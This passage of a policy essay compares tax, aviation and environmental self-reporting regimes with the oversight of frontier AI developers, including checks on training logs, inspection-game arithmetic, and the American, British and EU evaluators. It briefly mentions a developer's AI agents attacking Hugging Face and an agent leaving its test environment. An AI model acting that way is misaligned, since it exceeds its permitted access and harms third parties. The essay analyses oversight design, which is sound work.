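The company and the IRS agree on thresholds above which an issue is material. Suppose the company completes the sale of a factory on 10 June, and the sale exceeds the threshold. By 10 July it must tell the IRS what it knows, and by 8 September it must send a full written account with the facts, its proposed tax treatment, the law it relies on and supporting documents. The IRS then normally has 90 days to agree or disagree. An agreement with an AI developer could usefully copy the 90-day deadline, because a company has less reason to report promptly if the agency takes months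 to respond.

The IRS has the final say on which issues it reviews. It can also review tax shelters, suspected fraud and new kinds of transactions of any size, so a company can't avoid review of these by staying just under a size threshold.

Each company has an IRS account coordinator as its single point of contact for federal tax. The company names an employee as the coordinator's main counterpart, and the memorandum calls for "no communication barrier or filter" between the two sides. The people each side sends to meetings must have the authority to settle the matter under discussion.

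Within 30 days of the company filing its tax return, an officer signs a statement under penalty of perjury that the company disclosed and resolved every material issue, or lists the exceptions, according to the IRS's staff manual for the programme, *4.51.8 Compliance Assurance Process (CAP)* (2025). The memorandum may be unenforceable, but knowingly signing a false statement is a crime. The IRS then compares the return with what the two sides agreed and examines anything that doesn't match.

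The IRS can't issue a summons for documents during the cooperative phase, but it can after the company files. If a company breaks the terms, the IRS sends a written warning. If the problem isn't resolved within 30 days, the IRS ends the company's participation. The company can also withdraw at any time before filing. In both cases, the IRS can still carry out an ordinary audit.

### Lighter review for trusted companies

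A company with few issues and a good record can move to a phase called Compliance Maintenance, in which it discloses as much as before but the IRS reviews less of it. In 2019 the IRS added a third phase, called Bridge, for the lowest-risk companies. These companies disclosed nothing and got no review, but they also got no assurance that the IRS would accept their returns. They complained that this removed the most important part of the programme, as the IRS (2023) acknowledged when it announced a replacement. In the new version, companies send supporting documents after the end of the year and a draft return 30 days before filing, and the IRS can then accept the return.

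Companies asked for more review because it gave them certainty, so they could stop holding money in reserve for a tax bill that might arrive years later. AI evaluators can't offer anything as valuable, because no test can settle whether a model is safe the way an acceptance letter can settle a tax return. An agency could still promise a quick answer on whether a particular repair worked, which might be worth something to a company waiting to release a model.

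Lighter review for trusted companies also suits tax better than AI. A manufacturer with simple tax affairs this year will probably have them next year too. A developer that reported honestly on three models may train a fourth that can do something none of the others could. Its record is a reason to believe its reports, but not to test the fourth model less thoroughly.

### What the watchdogs could and could not measure

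CAP started with 17 companies, which the IRS picked partly because they had good relations with the agency and did not take aggressive tax positions. By 2012 it had 161 participants according to GAO, or 178 according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). That was roughly 0.3% of the large corporate taxpayers considered for audit that year, which GAO puts at about 60,000.

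TIGTA's *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback* (2013) compares CAP with ordinary audits of companies that had more than $250 million in assets, using averages for audits that closed in fiscal years 2007 to 2011.

| | CAP | Ordinary audits |
|---|---|---|
| Returns closed, five-year total | 273 | 17,214 |
| Total length of the review | 23.9 months | 39.4 months |
| Time from filing to the end of the review | 8.5 months | About 40 months |
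| IRS staff hours per return | 2,911 | 855 |
| Additional tax per return | $8.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Additional tax per staff hour | $2,939 | $8,448 |

Under the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), companies got an answer much sooner, but the IRS spent more than three times as many hours on each return. About three-quarters of those hours (77%) went on work before filing, when a company can correct a mistake without it ever appearing as additional tax. The revenue figures probably understate what CAP achieved, because neither the IRS nor the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration could measure those corrections.

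At 2,911 hours for each company and 1,800 working hours a year for each official, a similar programme for five AI developers would need roughly eight full-time staff. A frontier developer may well need more attention than a company's tax return.

GAO found that the IRS had set seven goals for CAP but had no numerical target for any of them. It had no measure for the first goal, ensuring that companies comply with tax law. IRS researchers had tried comparing the taxes that participants paid with those of similar companies outside the programme, but couldn't separate the effect of CAP from other influences. In a survey, 90% of participants said that CAP had made their tax position more certain. This shows that companies liked the programme, but they could have liked it because the IRS was missing problems.

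There is some evidence that CAP improved disclosure. In GAO's focus groups, IRS coordinators and corporate tax officials said that companies sometimes reported more than they had to because they feared removal. The threat of removal can work as a mild sanction if a company values the programme. But some coordinators worried that companies could game Compliance Maintenance, since they would know the IRS was looking less closely.

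The IRS later found that CAP had produced no savings, and it dropped its goal of using such savings to audit more companies. GAO records that the IRS also had no plans to expand the programme. CAP is still running, however, and the IRS (2026) is taking applications for 2027 until 30 October. Twenty years after the programme began, TIGTA (2025) planned a follow-up audit of whether it helps with enforcement.

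An AI agency could avoid some of this uncertainty by starting its random log checks in the first month, before the arrangement had time to change anyone's behaviour, which would give it a baseline that the IRS never had.

### Horizontal monitoring in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority started a similar programme, horizontal monitoring, in 2005 with a pilot of 20 large companies. "Horizontal" means that the authority treats the company as a partner rather than supervising it from above. The company signs a short covenant promising to raise any tax position that the authority might dispute, and the authority promises a quick opinion. The covenant doesn't change either side's legal rights or duties.

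The Dutch tax authority puts more weight than the IRS on a company's internal controls, the procedures that should catch a tax error before anyone files a return. Where these controls are good, the authority checks fewer transactions itself. This lets a small agency supervise a large company, but the agency has to be able to tell whether the controls work as the company describes them.

A government-appointed committee led by the tax professor Leo Stevens reviewed the programme in 2012. It supported the approach but found that the authority lacked the data to show what the programme had achieved, and it wanted ordinary audits to continue alongside the covenants. Later research has relied partly on companies' self-reports. For example, Goslinga, Siglé and Veldhuizen (2019) surveyed large Dutch organisations about their tax controls and how certain they felt about their taxes. Such surveys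 have the same weakness as the IRS's, because a company hiding something from the authority is unlikely to mention it in a questionnaire.

The Dutch have since tightened the terms. The largest and most complex companies now get individual supervision plans instead of covenants, and other large companies sign covenants for a fixed period. Frontier AI developers are more like the companies that get individual plans.

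### What Boeing told the FAA about the 737 MAX

Tax programmes that rely on trust have mostly had uncertain benefits. The way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The FAA has long delegated much of aircraft certification to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. A House committee found that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees when Boeing was developing the 737 MAX.

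The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed turns. It needed readings of both the wing's angle to the air and the force of the turn, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for the force reading. A single faulty angle sensor could then trigger the software soon after take-off.

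Two parts of the FAA needed to know about this. Its certification engineers decided whether the aircraft was safe to fly, and its Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training existing 737 pilots needed before they could fly the MAX. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which takes time and money, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

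Boeing described the original version of MCAS to the Aircraft Evaluation Group in 2015. On 30 March 2016, its chief technical pilot asked the group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. That November, he saw in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing later admitted that neither man corrected what Boeing had told the group.

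Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's certification staff that MCAS now operated more widely, but the Aircraft Evaluation Group made its training decision without that information. Its July 2017 training report did not mention MCAS and required only computer-based lessons. The Lion Air crash occurred in October 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. In both, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

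An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA in fragments rather than as one complete function. The panel thought the FAA would probably have examined the design more closely if it had understood MCAS more fully.

In its final report, in September 2020, the House committee also blamed the delegation system. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

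An AI developer could easily repeat this. It might tell the NSA that a model has better cyber skills and tell CAISI that its safeguards haven't changed, without either agency learning that the old safeguards are no longer enough. A single office that receives every notice would help only if it passes each one to the people who rely on the earlier information. Every safety decision could also include a list of the facts it depends on, so that a change to any of them reopens the decision. For the MAX, the list would have included "MCAS operates only in high-speed turns".

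### The settlement and the reform

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to the families of those who died, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change.

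In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent fraud, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The department then made a new agreement, worth about $1.1 billion, that let Boeing avoid prosecution. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 despite his reservations and the objections of victims' families. Even with a criminal charge and billions of dollars at stake, the case took almost five years to resolve and ended without a conviction of the company.

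The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input, and to report important changes. The FAA can still delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, because it doesn't have enough engineers to certify every part of an aircraft itself. But it must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and the act bars managers from interfering with their work. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

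The White House accord relies on a similar arrangement, in which an internal team at each AI company will check the company's controls. Team members owe no duty to a government agency, so they have less protection than Boeing's employees have now.

### Self-reporting under American environmental law

One programme with bad results and two with unclear ones can't show how often self-reporting works. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, who also worked on the factory audit study, have studied this using data from many industrial sites.

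The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy since 1995 that reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. A company that meets all the conditions does not pay the punitive part of the fine, though the EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The company must report a violation within 21 days of when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis to believe that it may have occurred, and must normally fix the problem within 60 days. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

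*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that sites were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if state law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. The threat of enforcement and the offer of leniency both seem to increase self-reporting.

A site might report one violation to look responsible and then continue operating as before. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used records from 1993 to 2003 on sites covered by the Clean Air Act to test when a promise to self-police led to better compliance. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, or if they already had a poor record.

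*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted inspections away from sites that reported their own violations, and that these sites later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The regulators' trust therefore seems to have been justified on average.

These studies can't rule out every other explanation, because the sites chose whether to report. A new manager might start reporting violations and also repair the equipment, and the two would then appear together in the data even if neither caused the other. But the pattern is plausible. Regular inspection seems to make voluntary promises more reliable, while a direct threat may produce a promise that the company doesn't keep. People in the AI debate often treat inspections and threats as the same thing. If the pattern applies to AI, routine examinations of every developer would support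 a voluntary agreement better than export controls on one of them.

### Who volunteers

The IRS can choose the companies that suit CAP and audit the rest as usual, so it doesn't need to persuade aggressive taxpayers to join. The EPA's results suggest that such companies would be poor candidates, since sites with bad records seldom followed through.

An AI agency can't choose this way, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and it most needs access to the ones it trusts least. The American evaluator has done better than the IRS in one respect, because most of the leading American developers have signed up, but it has little history to judge them by. This condition is therefore only partly met.

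### A ledger for training runs

Tax officials can check a company's reports against other parties' records. If a company claims to have paid a supplier $10 million, the supplier should have recorded the same amount as income, and a bank should have moved the money. CAP participants with public shareholders also file audited accounts. They must list uncertain tax positions on a separate form, and IRS staff compare that list with what each company told them during the year.

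A training run leaves plenty of records, but few of them have a second copy outside the company.

| What an agency wants to check | Best record | Who else may hold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large training run took place | Logs of chip use | A cloud provider or electricity company |
| What the model can do | Test results and saved checkpoints | Usually nobody |
| What an agent did on another company's server | The developer's network logs | The server's owner |
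| What an agent did on the developer's own systems | Internal logs | Usually nobody |
| Whether the company loosened a safeguard | The history of changes to its software | Customers who notice a difference |

The size of a training run is the easiest thing to check. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. The run takes about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The cloud provider's bill would show that a model this large might exist. But a developer that owns its data centre has no such bill, and an outsider who sees only its electricity use can't easily tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

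Nobody outside the company keeps a record of the model's abilities. But an evaluator can run a saved checkpoint again months later with a better test, while a tax auditor can't rerun a past sale. The agency does need to know that the company has supplied the right checkpoint. The developer could send the agency a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, each time it saves a checkpoint. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so the agency could confirm that it was testing the original without holding the weights.

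The same method could make it obvious if someone edited logs after an incident, but it couldn't show that the company had recorded everything. To check that, the agency would need to compare several sources, such as chip use, network traffic and the list of models in the monthly report. If the chips spent three weeks on a job that appears on no list, the agency would have good reason to ask about it. AI therefore has only pieces of the independent record that tax supervisors rely on, and an agreement would have to create most of the rest.

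### Repeated dealings and the threat of examination

CAP companies apply again every year, so a company that hides a transaction risks its place in the next round. AI developers also deal with evaluators repeatedly, since they release several models a year. The incentive to disclose is weaker if executives believe that one model could give them a lasting lead, because the agency's goodwill after that release will matter less. Boeing and the FAA had worked together for decades, but that didn't prevent the failure over MCAS. Long familiarity can make an agency slower to question what the company tells it.

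Most CAP participants would have faced an audit if they had not joined. When GAO studied the programme, about 88% of them were very large corporations that the IRS audited every year. They could choose a review that gave them an answer within about nine months of filing or one that took about four years. An American AI developer, however, can choose not to be tested at all. The EU is closer to the IRS's position because its AI Office can fall back on formal evaluations and fines.

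This threat can weaken even at the IRS. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that revenue from the agency's examinations fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, largely because it had lost staff. Its legal powers had not shrunk, but a company deciding whether to disclose an awkward transaction could reasonably think the IRS was less likely to find it.

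## Whether agencies can use the discretion they keep, and be trusted with it

A frontier developer can assess its evaluator's capacity, just as a company can assess the capacity of a shrinking IRS. The right to examine discourages concealment only if the agency is likely to use it and to find what the developer hid. Developers and the public also need some reason to believe that officials will handle the results honestly.

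### How often an agency has to look

The invented developer described earlier would lose $50 million by disclosing an incident. If it faces a $600 million fine for concealment, it does better to disclose once the chance of discovery passes about 8%. But examiners can open the right logs and still miss one night's entries. If they find a concealed event only half the time, the agency has to examine about 16% of cases to reach that 8% chance. If each month of a developer's records counts as a case, five developers produce 60 cases a year, and the agency has to examine about ten of them.

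With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the same developer discloses only if the chance of discovery is above 98%. Examiners who miss half of what they look for would find only half of the concealed events even if they went through every month of every developer's records, so more staff wouldn't solve this. The agency would need much better methods, or the legislature would have to set a much larger fine.

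Ten examinations a year would cost about $1.1 million if each took four people four weeks, which works out to about 3.6 full-time staff at $300,000 a person. CAISSI could pay for that out of $10 million, but it can't impose fines and has no clear right to see the logs.

These calculations treat the agency's habits as fixed, but each side responds to the other. If the agency examined every developer constantly, developers would conceal very little. Its staff, after months of reading clean logs, might reasonably turn to other work, and developers would again gain from concealing. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an early version in 1962 for inspectors checking an arms-control agreement. In the simplest version, the agency examines just often enough that the developer gains nothing by concealing, and the developer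 conceals just often enough to keep examinations worthwhile.

Suppose an examination costs the agency $100,000, officials think catching a concealed event is worth $2 million, and examinations catch half of such events. An examination is then worth $1 million on average when there is something to find, so it breaks even when one month in ten contains a concealed event. If the legislature doubled the fine to $1.2 billion, the agency could cut its examinations from about 15% of months to 8%, but concealment would stay at one month in ten. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this odd result in 1989. In a laboratory experiment published in 2009, Heiko Rauhut found that inspectors checked less when penalties rose, but that offending fell as well, so the simple model probably understates how much fines deter.

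Cheaper examinations reduce concealment even in the simple model. If preserved logs and a helpful contact halve the cost to $50,000, examinations break even when 5% of months contain a concealed event. Examinations are effectively more expensive for an agency that depends on consent, because it may lose the developer's cooperation by conducting an unwelcome one. If officials put that risk at $300,000, each examination effectively costs $400,000, and they won't think it worthwhile until 40% of months contain a concealed event.

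An agency can avoid much of this by committing in advance to a number of examinations. If it promises to examine ten of the 60 months each year, chosen at random, the developer in the example is better off disclosing every time, and the agency keeps looking even when the logs show no problems. An agency that is free to decide when to examine can also decide not to, so a law or agreement should probably set a minimum number of random examinations and leave any others to the agency's judgement.

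### Money and staff

CAISI's regular annual funding is $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total for 2026 at about $15 million, because the centre is also drawing on a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The difference between these figures explains why AP describes the British institute's budget as about eight times as large as CAISI's, while Transformer says almost six. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

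According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. It also has more money per person, some of which presumably pays for computing. The difference seems to show in the results. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is an imperfect measure, since the companies decide whom to credit and CAISI may have reported some flaws in classified form. CAISI does have very capable people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

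It has had trouble keeping a director. The White House pushed out Collin Burns after four days, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November, the head of NIST was still filling in as acting director. Someone who already runs a large federal agency has little time to decide whether to press a developer for its logs, and an acting director may prefer to leave a dispute to a successor. Staff have left too, according to AP, which doesn't give a number. Frequent turnover weakens the personal trust that the voluntary approach depends on.

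Congress has considered giving the centre more money. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but Transformer reports that a procedural ceiling limited a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to $20 million, only about a quarter of the British figure. The smaller bill would also write the centre's duties into law, which might do more for its independence than the money, because it would make the centre harder for an administration to sideline.

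The EU AI Office is harder to compare because its officials have a much wider job than AISI's testers. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025 and added 38 people to enforce the AI Act shortly before the office's powers took effect. The office supervises general-purpose models from start-ups as well as large companies. It also oversees products that developers build on their own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. An official who can judge a copyright policy may not be able to interpret an agent's network logs.

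### Who directs the American centre

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. The halt was supposed to last while the government put the June executive order into effect. By August the order's testing framework was finished and members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, but CAISI still wasn't publishing in November.

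CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies, so the government didn't necessarily learn less. But in a voluntary scheme, an agency that can't fine developers relies heavily on their fear of an embarrassing report. The June instruction removed most of the penalty by stopping publication. Officials may well have good reasons to withhold the details of how a model attacks a computer, but those reasons would hardly justify withholding a short summary of which models CAISI tested and whether developers had fixed the flaws.

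The government had already withdrawn its announcement of the May testing agreements. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website within a week. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal.

AP's November article cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and an informal arrangement leaves few records to check, so the details are uncertain. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry.

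A developer on bad terms with the president might have the opposite worry. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already led to severe measures against the company. If its engineers think that anything they tell CAISI could reach the White House the same day, they have a reason to say less. An evaluator's independence therefore affects both what developers disclose and how far the public can trust its findings.

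Other people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a decent case, because CAISI hasn't had much influence from a distance. It apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the June export controls took them off the market, but Transformer concludes that its results had little effect on the decision, which cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders fought over. A national security memo that month also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

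Britain's experience suggests that an evaluator can be close to political leaders and still do credible work. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. Yet AISI has continued to publish, even when its own tests went badly wrong. In the American case, outsiders currently can't see what CAISI finds or what officials decide. They could compare the two if CAISI formally reported to the White House and could publish without its approval.

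### The unpublished framework

Merve Hickok argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the June order weakens the usual checks on an agency's discretion. The order doesn't require officials to send Congress an unclassified summary of their reviews, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audited the tax programme. People who want to know how officials use the framework have to rely on leaks, questions from Congress or the courts.

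Protect Democracy, a non-profit that brings cases about abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asked the court to speed up the framework's release. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson said records being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

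The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter on 30 October, the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold them all in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter.

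Although the contents are unavailable, the index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify the trusted partners that officials had cleared to receive a model before its release. The earliest record is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before they had a finished framework. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. This slightly eases the fear that officials pick their friends, since the names seem to come from the companies' own customers, but officials still decide which ones to clear.

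Protect Democracy had also asked which law authorised the framework. The government pointed to a May draft of the executive order, which it withheld, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of internal deliberations, among other grounds. The public can read the final order but not the legal reasoning behind it.

The case for withholding is stronger for some of these records than for others. A developer might stop sharing its customer list if the government released it. The framework, however, contains the rules that officials apply to companies. The government says that disclosing it could gravely damage national security and that it can't separate out any part that is safe to release. It also relies on an exemption for internal deliberations, although courts have long held that that exemption doesn't normally cover a final policy an agency is applying. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on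 the government's claims as of early November. An agency that wants companies to report candidly could protect what they disclose and still publish the rules for handling it.

### Washington's request about British testing

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the account to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The White House and the companies didn't confirm it publicly, but the senior administration official defended the request to Politico, so the report is hard to dismiss as a rumour.

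The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had told CAISI to stop publishing. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with its partners, and described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model". The concern is reasonable if a model can find flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies use. The policy sets an order of testing but doesn't ban British access, which may be why AISI could still test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

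Going second can still put an evaluator at a serious disadvantage. If the American review lasts 30 days and the developer plans to release the model a week later, AISI has only that week to evaluate it, and the developer may be reluctant to fix serious problems so late.

Less than three weeks later, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary, says that American developers can now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

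AISI may have done nothing wrong here. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had told Parliament earlier in September that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented large jumps in capability. But those relationships were with companies that also have to stay on good terms with Washington. When access rests on a developer's consent, anyone with enough influence over the developer can change its mind, as Washington apparently did just by asking and could do again.

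A British law requiring access would make such a request harder to follow quietly. But the US government could still impose export controls, as it did in June, and a developer would then have to break one country's law to obey the other's. As a more modest step, the developer could promise to tell AISI whenever another government asks it to delay or withhold a model, unless the law forbids it, so that British officials would at least know why a model hadn't arrived.

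### The first European requests

Less than four weeks after gaining its new powers, the European Commission had used them to demand information from leading developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Technology Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had told a reporter about the requests by 26 August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which can't be right if Virkkunen had described them by the 26th. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by privacy lawyer Andreas Mätzler, gives the more plausible date of 24 August.

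The Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked about model safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models already on the market. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the Commission's informal talks.

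The copyright requests follow Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid fairly closely, because companies that had ignored informal contact received a formal demand. They also show how a broad mandate can divide an agency's attention. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, so a copyright complaint is easier to prove than a dangerous capability, and an agency under pressure to show results may be tempted to start with copyright.

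Lawyers describe the requests as binding, but the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves slight doubt. Under the act's separate rules for AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers and misleads the Commission. The provision on fines for general-purpose models, however, covers failure to comply with an information request as well as false or incomplete answers, so the developers probably had to reply.

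There is no public evidence that the answers to the Commission's questions had led to a fine or a compulsory test of a model by early December, which isn't surprising after three months. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, but it needs people who can run the evaluation. It does sometimes go further than asking questions. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X's Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

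The prospect of these powers may already have improved disclosure. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents before announcing them, Commission officials said, according to a Reuters report in Financial Express. Australia, which had no comparable power over OpenAI, learned of the Medicare breach about a month after the company recorded it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the incidents differ. The attack on Hugging Face was already public when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so the company had less to gain from waiting.

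### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the strongest power of any American agency to demand records from developers, but it enforces consumer protection and competition law and isn't an AI evaluator. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which require a company to produce documents, answer written questions or send someone to testify. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports for a general study, without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments and partnerships in AI. Its staff published their findings a year later.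 In that time, a frontier developer might have replaced its leading model more than once.

In the fourteen-week example, an FTC investigator could therefore demand the bug tickets from the February break-in, while CAISI could only request them. But she would be checking whether the developer had deceived its customers. If it had told them that its agents couldn't leave their test environment, the tickets might show that this was false. If it had made no such promise, she might have no case, however dangerous the agent was. The FTC also has no team that could rerun the agent to see whether the repair worked.

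FTC investigations usually stay confidential until the agency sues or settles, so outsiders can't tell how far this one has progressed. Outsiders may also doubt the agency's independence, because President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. A developer could struggle to tell whether investigators chose it for its conduct or its politics.

On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Reuters' account gives no legal basis, deadline or penalty for this duty, so it may depend on goodwill as much as the rest of the American scheme. If the reports do arrive, CAISSI has staff who could read them and decide which logs to request, and the FTC could force a reluctant company to hand over the logs. Combining the two agencies' abilities would give the government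 something close to a working right to examine, but developers would then have to treat every conversation with CAISSI as possible evidence against them.
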